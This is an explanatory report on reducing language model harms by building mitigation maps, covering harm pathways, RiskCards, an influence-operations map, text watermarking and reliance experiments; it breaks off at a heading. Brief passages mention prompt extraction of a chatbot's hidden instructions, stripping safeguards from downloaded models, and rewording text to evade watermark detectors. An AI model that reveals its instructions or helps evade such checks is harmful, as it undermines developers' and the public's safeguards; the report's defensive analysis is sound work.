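# Reducing one language model harm at several levels: product design, technical research, policy and operations

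## Language model harms and the levels at which they can be reduced

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, such as answers, summaries, translations and code. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can contribute to many kinds of harm. A chatbot may print a stranger's home address, give a wrong drug dose, or answer a suicidal person's question about methods without mentioning a helpline. Several groups can help reduce most of these harms. Researchers can change the model, designers can change the product around it, company staff can decide who gets access, and lawmakers can set rules. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) advised planners to list the possible measures against a risk and then apply several of them together.

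### From training text to a user's screen

At its core a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole sequence of T words is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=p(w_1)\,p(w_2\mid w_1)\cdots p(w_T\mid w_1,\dots,w_{T-1})$$

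Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until sequences from the training text receive high probability, and many of the model's harms follow from this. If the text contains slurs or phone numbers, the model becomes more likely to output them. Because the training objective doesn't measure truth, a falsehood that people often repeat can receive a higher probability than a fact that few have written down.

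Users interact with a language model only after developers have adjusted the distribution it learned from text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages in the making of a current system. Developers and data workers first collect text from across the internet and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, the model then learns the patterns of the text over weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but gives unpolished responses. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the answers they prefer, which shapes how the model responds to a request, including whether it refuses.

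The next stage is system integration, in which developers join the model to other components, such as a chat window or a filter (a separate program or model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes some of them). Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system containing several models, an interface, content processing and web access. The last two stages are release and monitoring. A company may offer the system through a website or a programming interface, or it may publish the model's weights (its internal numbers) for anyone to download. It can then gather feedback and make corrections, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

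This work can be split between a developer, which is an organisation that trains a model, and a deployer, which is an organisation that puts a model into a product or service. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. A bank that pays for access to another organisation's model and builds a customer-service chatbot on it is only a deployer. The bank cannot change the text on which the developer trained the model, but it can choose the interface, add a filter, or decide that the chatbot will not discuss certain subjects.

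### Harm, risk and mitigation

In this report, a harm is damage that a language model helps cause to a person, group or society. The damage may be physical, psychological, financial or of another kind. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms by severity, also includes damage to organisations and the environment.

A language model is seldom the only cause of a harm. Weidinger and colleagues describe the case of Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The company had gathered user data without consent. It had also uploaded a model containing personal information to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At least three separate decisions or failures contributed to the privacy violation. A class-action lawsuit and a fine followed.

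Risk is the possibility of a harm, judged by how likely and how severe it is. *AI Harmonics* multiplies the probability of a failure by its expected impact. This gives a single number for ranking risks, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm rated 1,000 gets the same score as a certain harm rated 1. For planning, it is more useful to keep likelihood and severity separate, because an intervention often changes only one of them.

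*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Deleting home addresses from the training text makes a model less likely to leak them. A complaints channel through which a victim can quickly get an address blocked limits how many people see it, though it doesn't prevent the first disclosure. Both are mitigations, and some risk usually remains after both.

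### The 2021 report

Weidinger and her co-authors worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences to identify 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxic language; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses, such as fraud; harms from conversing with a system that seems human; and harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a conference version, keeps the 21 risks and the six areas but renames some of them.

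The taxonomy labels each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and some of those labels are now out of date. It lists over-reliance on human-seeming chatbots as anticipated, but by 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing companion apps with tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show patterns of greater loneliness and less social engagement. The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out harms that occur during training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. The 2022 version excludes risks tied to specific applications, such as psychotherapy chatbots, so anyone planning for a particular product has to add to the list.

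The part that has aged better is the short discussion of what to do. Weidinger and colleagues hold that successful mitigation has three requirements:

1. Understand the point of origin of a risk, meaning the step in making or using a model at which it first arises, and its connections to other risks.
2. Identify suitable mitigations.
3. Allocate responsibility clearly, and carry the measures out.

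### Seven kinds of mitigation, four levels

For the second requirement, the paper lists seven kinds of mitigation without grouping them, and gives an example or two of each. Six of them fall into four levels when sorted by the kind of work involved, and the other fits no single level.

| Kind of mitigation | Examples given in 2021 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | Interface decisions on digital assistants | Product design |
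| Technical research | More robust language models | Technical research |
| AI ethics and language-processing research | Better benchmarks (standard tests) and datasets for further training | Technical research |
| Operational solutions | Limited release of a model; funding of particular applications | Operations |
| Research management | Turning research toward particular aspects of language models | Operations |
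| Social or public policy interventions | Regulatory frameworks and guidelines | Policy |
| Participatory projects | Better datasets | Several levels |

Research management is classed here under operations because it consists of managers' decisions about money and staff, and the 2022 version gives the allocation of research funding as an example of an operational solution. This placement is debatable, since the effects of research management eventually show up in models, which is a reason to class it under technical research.

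Participatory dataset projects are harder to assign to one level. In these projects, the people whose language or lives the data describe help decide what to collect, how to label it and who may use it. Creating a dataset for training or testing models is technical research, but paying participants and keeping the arrangement going is operational work, and control over later use can raise legal questions. Weidinger and colleagues give a practical reason for involving participants: stereotypes vary by place and change over time, so no research team can know all the relevant ones, and the people harmed by them often have that knowledge.

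More recently, Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into four categories. Operational processes, such as testing and monitoring, made up 36% of the total, governance and oversight 30%, transparency and accountability 21%, and technical and security measures 12%. Another 2% fit none of the categories. The operational and technical categories resemble the operations and technical levels, and governance overlaps with policy, though much of it concerns a company's own board and internal rules. Product design is not among the four categories or their 23 subcategories.

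This is most likely because the documents chosen mostly address organisations that build or deploy the most capable models. Still, a planner who worked only from such frameworks could easily overlook the interface. General lists also don't always link measures to risks. Seven of the 13 documents do so explicitly, two by implication and four not at all, so a reader may learn that "monitoring" is good practice without learning which risks it reduces. Starting from one risk and asking what would reduce it, as the 2021 report recommends, avoids that problem. The result is a mitigation map, a table that lists each measure with the stage it interrupts, its level and the actor who can carry it out.

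### Where a risk begins and where to act on it

The 2021 report uses the leaking of private data as its worked example. The risk originates in the training text, which contains private data that the model can reproduce, so developers can redact or curate that text. They can also train the model to make leaks less likely, for instance with differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can infer about a single person. The company can also restrict who may use the model and for what. Weidinger and colleagues recommend pursuing such measures in parallel.

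The report calls a harm's point of origin only a "partial guide" to reducing it and notes that a solution further downstream can be more tractable. The scale of training is a large part of the reason. Nobody can expect to find every private detail in text from across the internet, and the report acknowledges that both redaction and differentially private training may be impractical for such text. If a problem is discovered after release, repeating pre-training takes more weeks or months of computation, while a filter can be added to the finished system. A deployer who bought access to the model can only act downstream.

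The origin still matters because it determines which measures can work. Suppose a chatbot states correctly that a certain person is gay. It may have reproduced a sentence from its training text, or it may have inferred the fact from how the person writes, using patterns it learned from other people's data. The two violations look alike to that person, but redacting the training text helps only against the leak, because in the case of inference the text contained nothing about that person to redact. For that case, the 2021 report suggests preventing the model from making certain types of inference, a measure that may depend on the application.

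In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues add that developers may deal with some risks more effectively during early research and training than during product development, and they point to harms already present in the training data, such as hateful language. Later fixes can also cause harm. The same paper reports that tools for removing toxic language disproportionately misclassify what members of marginalised groups write. A filter like this would protect some users from insults but silence others, so its low cost is a poor reason to stop looking for ways to reduce the harm earlier in development.

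### Harms one designer can fix and harms that need many actors

Risks also differ in how many people it takes to reduce them. The 2021 report contrasts two risks, the first of which is the stereotype of the submissive female assistant. Companies have commonly given voice assistants a female voice and a deferential manner. A study of five assistants in South Korea, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, found that all five had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Such designs present the role of servant as naturally a woman's. A product team can undo most of this harm on its own by offering non-gendered voices or many different ones. The wording of the replies can also imply a gender, and changing that may take a filter or further training. All of this work can happen inside one company, with no new law and no agreement among competitors.

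Misinformation is different because developers control only part of the problem. Part of its cause is technical and follows from the formula above. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are nearly the same string of words, and a model that learns which strings are likely has no dependable way to tell which is true. Developers can reduce errors, for example by having the system look up sources. But the damage also depends on what happens after the answer appears, including whether readers check it and how much a society still trusts its shared sources of information. The paper therefore calls for concerted action by policymakers, civil society and others, in addition to each developer's work on its own model.

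The third requirement, allocating responsibility, matters more when a harm involves more actors. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues assigned much of the responsibility to the organisations that train models, because few outsiders could study a raw model, research quickly turned into products, and the same organisations often did both the research and the product development. The first reason is weaker now that outsiders can download some models, examine and change them, and remove their safeguards.

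Expert opinion has nevertheless stayed close to the original answer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. These judgements are about who ought to act and don't predict whether they will. The study distinguishes three meanings of "responsible": being able to address a risk, being obliged to, and being the one whose failure to act lets the harm happen. All three apply to the same product team in the case of the assistant's voice, but to different people in the case of misinformation, some of whom have never trained or sold a model.

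## Building a mitigation map for one risk

Reducing misinformation requires people who have never trained or sold a model. Planners tend to leave them out when they start from the model, and can find them more easily when they start from the risk. Building the map takes five steps: describe the risk narrowly, draw the chain of events that leads to damage, list possible measures for each link, score the measures, and look for gaps and for measures that depend on one another.

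### Describing the risk narrowly

"Misinformation" is too broad a subject for one map. A chatbot that gives a user the wrong date for an election can cost that person a vote, while the same wrong date in a short story harms nobody. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, propose a template for getting from a broad heading to something a planner can act on. They call it a RiskCard, and whoever writes one has to do six things:

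1. Name the risk and describe where it begins and ends.
2. Give evidence that it causes harm, or a realistic scenario.
3. Place it in existing taxonomies, such as the one from DeepMind.
4. State who may suffer, and from what kind of harm.
5. State what has to happen before the harm occurs.
6. Show a prompt and a harmful output, from a real exchange where possible.

The template lists five groups that may be harmed: the organisations that provide a model, developers, readers, publishers, and the people whom the text describes, who may never learn that it exists. The card for hate speech lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the targeted group and legal harm to the publisher. A publisher who disavows the text avoids the legal harm, but the text still harms readers and the targeted group.

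The conditions for harm are the most useful part of a card for someone looking for mitigations. One of the finished cards covers "prompt extraction", in which a user gets a chatbot to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. Extraction does damage only if an outsider obtains the real instructions, recognises them as real and uses them. A developer could try to make extraction harder, which is a technical problem with no complete solution. The developer could also keep anything valuable out of the instructions, so that a successful extraction gives the outsider nothing useful. There are fewer options for hate speech, because reading the text is enough to hurt the reader, so a measure that protects readers has to act before the text reaches the screen.

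Derczynski and colleagues allow both a card for "hate speech" and a narrower one for "misogyny" if different products need them. A reasonable rule is to split a risk when the obvious measure against one part would do nothing about the other. For example, their starter set of cards treats encouraging self-harm and failing to react when a user mentions it as separate risks, because a filter that blocks encouragement will not make the model give that user a helpline number.

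Derczynski and colleagues also advise against writing a card for a risk without clear evidence of harm. This rule suits an auditor who has to check a product this month, but it is too strict for a planner. In 2021 it could have excluded over-reliance on companion chatbots, which was then only an anticipated risk. The card template allows for a realistic scenario, which is a better standard for planners.

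### Drawing the harm pathway

The next step is to write down how the harm comes about. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use a chain of five events: development, diffusion (users gain access), use, initial harm and impact. They place a different type of intervention just before each event.

The paper's running example is spear phishing, fraud using messages tailored to a particular recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to a company's staff, gains access to its systems and steals sensitive information. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the information to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it. The measures in the first two rows below are general examples from the paper, and the rest are specific to the phishing case.

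| Event | In the phishing example | Intervention before it | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | Development | Train the model to refuse more harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Diffusion | Release the model in stages; remove customers who break the terms of service |
| Use | The criminal generates messages to staff | Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
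| Initial harm | A message succeeds and the criminal gets into the systems | Defence | Train staff to recognise phishing; let very few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | A foreign state uses the stolen information and people die | Remedy | Keep some false documents on the servers; give staff with relevant know-how less reason to work for that state |

Bernardi and colleagues define each later intervention by holding the earlier events fixed. Defence, for example, means reducing the initial harm given that the harmful use takes place. For a single possible attack, with U for the use, H for the initial harm and L for the eventual loss, this amounts to a product:

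$$E[L]=P(U)\times P(H\mid U)\times E[L\mid H]$$

Avoidance lowers the first factor, defence the second and remedy the third. Halving any one factor halves the expected loss, so planners have no general reason to prefer the earliest measure. The formula assumes that the loss can arise only along this path and that changing one factor does not affect the others. The second assumption can fail because criminals adjust. If they can find the addresses of only ten employees, they may put more work into each message, which raises the second factor as the first falls.

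A measure's place in the chain depends on which event it interrupts, not on when someone carries it out. The company has to plant its false documents before any attack, but they count as a remedy because they reduce what the buyer gains from a successful theft. Courts punish criminals after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues class punishment under avoidance because it mainly deters people from trying.

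The paper calls the first two interventions "capability-modifying" and the other three "adaptation", and it argues that work on advanced AI has relied too heavily on changing or restricting models. One reason it gives is the falling cost of training. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. As more groups become able to build a given capability, governments find it harder to control all of them. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

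This is a good argument for filling in the later rows. However, adaptation moves much of the work from the few companies that build models to the many organisations that receive the phishing messages, most of which had no say in the matter. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback at length.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest starting from one event and working outwards. A planner who starts with an outsider getting into the company's systems will notice that a disloyal employee can cause the same initial harm, and that the intruder might damage physical infrastructure instead of selling documents. Each branch may need its own measures.

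### Listing candidates

After drawing the chain of events, the planner takes each event in turn and lists what a designer, a researcher, an operations team or a lawmaker could do just before it, and which organisation would do it. It is better to list too many ideas than too few at this stage, because the planner will score them later and drop the weak ones.

The catalogue of 831 mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected is a useful source of prompts. A planner can go through its 23 subcategories and ask what each would mean for the risk at hand. For phishing, "access management" might mean checks on customers who request thousands of near-identical personal messages, and "incident reporting" might mean a channel through which one targeted company can warn others.

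The number of entries in a subcategory is a poor guide to its value. Testing and auditing has 127 entries and risk management has 125, together 30% of the total, while staged deployment has eight and model alignment has nine. Saeri and colleagues warn that these counts don't show how important a measure is or how many organisations have adopted it. The two largest subcategories also protect people only indirectly, since someone still has to fix the faults that a test finds. "Risk management" also has no settled meaning across the documents. In an expert survey that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management.

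The catalogue has more serious limits for this purpose. Many entries name no risk, and Saeri and colleagues did not rate any entries for effectiveness, cost or interaction with other measures. They tried sorting the entries by risk and by actor, but chose a structure that fit more of them. They call linking measures to risks a critical next step for research, and until that is done, planners have to make the links themselves. The scan also left out sector-specific measures, and the documents it covered contain comparatively little about buyers, users and affected communities. Anti-phishing training at the targeted company, one of the more practical measures in the example above, does not clearly fit any of the 23 subcategories.

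The 2024 generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contributed 203 entries to the scan, more than any other source. The profile defines 12 risks and ties its suggested actions to them, so a planner can start from the risk that fits. For example, phishing comes under "information security", and recommendations to self-harm come under "dangerous, violent, or hateful content". Use of the profile is voluntary.

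The actions in the profile mostly concern governance, content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from), testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. NIST explains that its working group limited itself to those four subjects. It also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. If the profile suggests no action for some part of a harm pathway, the most likely reason is that the group did not examine that part.

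### Scoring each candidate

A long list is only useful if the planner can tell the promising entries from the hopeless ones. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, apply four tests to every measure they consider:

- Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build the measure, leaving politics aside.
- Social feasibility is whether anyone is likely to carry it out. It depends on whether one actor can do so alone, whether that actor has an incentive, and whether existing law and industry standards allow it.
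- Downside risk is the damage the measure could do, such as censorship or bias against particular languages and cultures.
- Impact is how far the measure would reduce the threat if someone did put it into practice.

Adding the four scores together would hide the difference between a mitigation that is impossible and one that is easy but weak. Goldstein and colleagues give an extreme case of each. Finding and removing all AI-written text on the internet would end the threat completely, but nobody can do it. Warning people about AI-written text is easy and achieves little. A planner should discard the first and might as well do the second, yet their totals could be similar.

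The paper assesses the measures in words, not numbers, and deliberately leaves the choice of which are worth trying to whoever would have to act. This will frustrate readers who want a ranking, but different actors have different priorities. A social media company and a human rights organisation, for example, are unlikely to give the same weight to the loss of online anonymity.

### An early map: AI-written influence operations

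Goldstein and colleagues used the tests to map one risk in detail, that propagandists will use language models to write text for influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience's opinions. Their paper grew out of a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which held a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. It was published in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release, and its judgements about technology are now dated, but as an example of the method it is still one of the most complete maps available.

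The authors reason that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a means of spreading the text and an audience open to influence. Each need corresponds to a stage at which others can intervene. The table lists all 14 measures in the paper. We added the levels, and some measures could reasonably be placed at a different one.

| Stage | Actor and measure | Level | Promise | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
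| Design and construction | AI developers make outputs more detectable | Technical research | Investigators easily discover AI-written campaigns | Technically hard; developers must coordinate |
| Design and construction | AI developers make models more sensitive to facts | Technical research | Models become less effective at spreading falsehoods | Methods still immature; affects only some operations |
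| Design and construction | Developers spread "radioactive" data online | Technical research | Text from later models becomes easier to detect | May not work; easy to circumvent |
| Design and construction | Governments restrict the collection of training data | Policy | Fewer new models in countries that comply | Needs strong political will |
| Design and construction | Governments control access to AI hardware | Policy | Some future models never come into being | Could raise international tension and hurt legitimate firms |
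| Access | AI providers restrict use more tightly | Operations | Propagandists struggle to obtain the best models | Providers must coordinate; legitimate users may lose out |
| Access | AI providers adopt new norms for releasing models | Operations | Fewer people can get hold of future models | Public models stay public; power gathers in a few companies |
| Access | AI providers close security vulnerabilities | Operations | Theft and tampering become harder | Blocks only one route to a model |
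| Dissemination | Platforms and AI providers identify AI content together | Operations | Better odds of detecting a campaign | Misses platforms that stay out, and perhaps encrypted channels |
| Dissemination | Platforms require "proof of personhood" before posting | Product design | Campaigns cost more to run | Determined operators can often beat the tests |
| Dissemination | Bodies that rely on public comments reduce their exposure to AI text | Operations | Fake opinion does less to distort consultations | May discourage real people from commenting |
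| Dissemination | Many organisations adopt provenance standards | Several levels | AI content becomes easier to detect | Needs coordination on a very large scale |
| Belief formation | Institutions run media literacy campaigns | Policy | Campaigns have less effect on their audience | May lower trust in genuine content |
| Belief formation | Developers offer AI tools to consumers | Product design | People are more likely to find good information | Tools may be biased; people may rely on them too much |

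"Radioactive" data is data altered imperceptibly so that a model trained on it leaves traces in its output. With images, the method worked even when only 1% of the training data was altered. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that it would work on text, because a short passage has much less room for a hidden pattern. They also objected on ethical grounds, because the plan requires someone to secretly post large amounts of doctored content online.

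No measure passed all four tests. Closing security vulnerabilities came close, because a company can do it alone and the authors saw no obvious downside. But it helps only as long as private models are better for propaganda than public ones. Tighter restrictions on use face a collective action problem, because strict providers deter paying customers and a propagandist can move to the most lenient provider.

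Some measures could help the propagandist. Most successful operations build on something true, so a more factual model might write more persuasive propaganda. An operator could also hire someone to pass a proof-of-personhood test, which might make the operator's account look more credible. Neither problem is apparent from the measure's purpose, which is a good reason to score downside risk separately from impact.

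Twelve of the map's 14 measures act on the supply of misleading text, and only two act on the people who read it. Goldstein and colleagues regard measures that address only supply as partial solutions, since people share false stories, whether written by a person or a model, for entertainment or to gain status in their group.

### Empty cells and shared dependencies

After assigning each measure a stage and a level, the planner can look for combinations that no measure covers. The table above has no policy measures at the access or dissemination stage, and no product design measures before dissemination.

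Some gaps are harmless. Interface designers have little to do with how a model is built, so few measures can be expected from them at that stage. Policy measures are missing for a different reason, which is that Goldstein and colleagues name the institution that would carry out each measure but leave open whether a regulator should compel it. A law requiring providers to check their customers would therefore fall under the entry on tighter restrictions and not appear as a policy measure. Planners can avoid this by using separate columns for who would act and who could compel them to.

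The most important gap in the 2023 map is that it ends when the audience believes the propaganda. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out measures to reduce the harm that follows. It also leaves out attempts to change propagandists' intentions, such as threats of retaliation. Bernardi and colleagues include both kinds of measure in a shorter map of election manipulation. Governments can make interference a crime, and after a suspected operation they can hold an open, impartial investigation or, in extreme cases, rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

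Planners also need to mark which measures depend on other measures. In 2023, social media companies could not reliably recognise AI-written posts, because the available tools failed on such short texts. Joint identification therefore depends on help from AI providers, who could, for instance, store their models' outputs so that they can trace a suspicious post to an account. If the providers don't keep such records, the partnership loses most of its value.

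Other measures have a shared failure, meaning that a single cause makes several of them fail at once. For example, if a capable model without protections is freely available for download, propagandists can use it instead of a model with detectable outputs or one trained to respect facts. They also have no need to get round a provider's restrictions, wait for a restricted release or steal anything. The availability of that one model therefore weakens at least five of the 14 measures. A planner who only counts measures will overestimate the defence. The planner will learn more by listing what must be true for each measure to work and counting how often the same condition appears.

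### Three entries in 2026

Scores can go out of date quickly, as text watermarking shows. Goldstein and colleagues called it an open question whether developers could build language models with detectable outputs. By November 2025, Google was watermarking text from Gemini, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). OpenAI had developed a method but had not released it, partly because it feared stigmatising non-native English speakers. The institute found no text watermark at Anthropic.

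Within a year, both companies had changed course in response to a European Union law on marking AI content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking applies wherever Claude is available. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

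The technique that won out works at the sampling step, when software picks the next word from the model's list of probabilities. The software slightly favours some plausible words according to a hidden pattern. A detector that has the pattern can check whether a text matches it more often than chance would explain. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's version works entirely at this step and doesn't record who the customer is.

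On the four tests, technical feasibility has gone from doubtful to demonstrated, and a law has supplied much of the coordination that the authors thought might be unachievable. The downside risk looks worse than it did. The 2023 paper identified few obvious drawbacks provided that false alarms were rare, but Axios points out that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy up a human draft may publish a text with an AI mark on it. The mark would be technically correct but would mislead readers about who wrote the text. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the watermark is not definitive proof that Claude wrote something. The impact on propaganda is probably small so far, because operators can still choose an unmarked model and a social media post contains few words for a detector to analyze.

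The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies, publishers and others, has a standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a file. In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues described the standard as a promising but unproven proposal. By August 2026, according to InfoQ, AI providers had converged on it for images, audio and video. EBU Spotlight, a service of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's Gemini can check files for these records.

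The records are easy to lose. OpenAI acknowledges that people can strip them out, and that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can destroy them, so it adds an invisible watermark to images as a second signal. The 2023 paper had already identified a larger problem for influence operations that consist of text, which is that anyone can copy words out of a file and paste them elsewhere without the record. If a planner ticked off "provenance standards adopted" on the 2023 map, that would be accurate for files but not for text, which is what the map covers.

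The entry on cooperation between platforms and AI providers has progressed least, judging by the public evidence about text. A watermark helps only if someone who receives the text can detect it. In late 2025 Google allowed only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers to use its text detector. OpenAI's public verification tool covers images and audio, and according to the company blog Vappingo, access to OpenAI's text detector is limited for now to approved researchers and expert organisations. One reason for this caution is that a propagandist with a detector could keep rewording a text until it passed. But the restrictions leave the cell for cooperation with platforms largely empty, even though developers have filled the watermarking cell it depends on.

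### Where mapping goes wrong

Even a careful map can mislead, because the person drawing it has to choose where the events in the chain begin and end. Bernardi and colleagues concede that any real case involves a huge number of causal steps, which people could fit to their framework in "various equally valid ways". For example, Goldstein and colleagues put proof of personhood under dissemination, the third of their four stages. Bernardi and colleagues list a nearly identical measure under avoidance, before the harmful use has happened, because they count spreading the propaganda as part of the use. Both placements are defensible, but a planner checking the "use" stage would find a gap on Goldstein's map and none on Bernardi's. Some empty cells therefore result from how the chain was divided, not from a lack of measures. The simplest check is to have two people draw the chain separately and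 compare the results, paying most attention to measures that appear in only one of them.

Who helps build the map matters even more than which events it includes. An AI company working alone on the phishing case would probably think of refusals and account bans. Someone who has run security for an ordinary office is more likely to suggest that a colleague must approve access to sensitive files. Bernardi and colleagues say that anyone modelling a threat should take account of the interests and views of all relevant stakeholders, but stakeholders can't object to an omission if they aren't involved.

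The influence operations map probably suffered from this. The workshop behind it brought together experts on AI, disinformation and policy, and the paper assesses the measures mainly for the United States. Its conclusions note that social media companies have often applied their existing protections unequally between English-speaking countries and other regions. Someone who spoke for users in one of those other regions might have proposed hiring more moderators who read the local language, which is not among the map's 14 entries. The map covers only measures aimed at language models, and moderators would help against propaganda of every kind, but people targeted by propaganda might have chosen a different scope.

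Derczynski and colleagues build wider participation into their method. They argue that members of a stereotyped group are the best judges of which stereotypes hurt them and how. They also want assessors to be independent of the company that provides the model, because a company assessing its own product has a conflict of interest. They acknowledge that manual assessment costs money and that reading harmful outputs every day can harm the assessors. Inviting the people most affected by a risk to assess it may therefore expose them to more of it.

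The last danger is that a company may treat a finished map as an achievement in itself, and show it to a regulator or a journalist as evidence that it takes a risk seriously. Derczynski and colleagues warn that an organisation may treat documentation as box-ticking and feel absolved of responsibility. They sum this up as "documentation != mitigation", where "!=" means "is not equal to". Most of the maps and catalogues described here carry similar warnings. Goldstein and colleagues say they don't aim to endorse particular measures, Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of theirs, and Saeri and colleagues recorded measures that exist on paper without judging whether they work.

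Two more columns make the mistake harder to make. One records whether anyone is carrying out the measure, and the other records evidence that it has reduced the harm. On most maps, an accurate record would leave both columns nearly blank at first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend monitoring each measure once it is in place so that planners can expand, change or drop it, and then returning to the risks that remain. They also warn that people may know the right response and still not act on it. They cite smoking, where society took decades to adopt protective measures after the dangers were widely understood.

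## Product design: interfaces, personas and defaults

Researchers can test whether a product design measure reduces harm more easily than they can test most other work on language models, because they can show people two versions of a screen and compare what they do. Many such experiments concern overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that voter registration closes on Friday when it actually closes on the Monday before. The person misses the deadline only if they act on the wrong date without checking it, and the screen can make checking more or less likely. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product teams, calls overreliance "a design-level harm as much as a model-level one". In the harm pathway formula, most design measures lower the chance that a wrong answer does damage without changing the number of wrong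 answers.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers in real conversations, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Some experiments measure only trust, but people who say they distrust an answer may still act on it.

### Source links and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answer appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta.

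| What came with the reply | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone helped in both columns. Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong, which is a problem because chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. The figure for bare wrong answers is high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

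Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

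The links had a more limited effect than the table suggests, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. The experiment also tested a favourable case, because the links were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even though they supported the answer only weakly. Even in Kim's experiment, links made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong.

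A designer who cared only about overreliance would keep the links and drop the explanation. But people can also reject answers that are right, and how much that matters depends on how accurate the model is. If *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right, Kim's figures imply these shares of correct final answers:

$$\text{links only: } 0.734a+0.318(1-a)$$

$$\text{links and explanation: } 0.799a+0.231(1-a)$$

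The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57. Above that, adding the explanation leaves people with more correct answers overall, although they also accept more wrong ones. For 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, people with links only would accept 68 wrong answers and reject 239 right ones. With the explanation added, they would accept 77 and reject 181. This assumes that people would treat a better model as they treated Theta, which is doubtful. Still, 58 fewer needless rejections probably justify nine more accepted errors in a trivia app, but may not if the errors are wrong drug doses.

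### Expressing uncertainty

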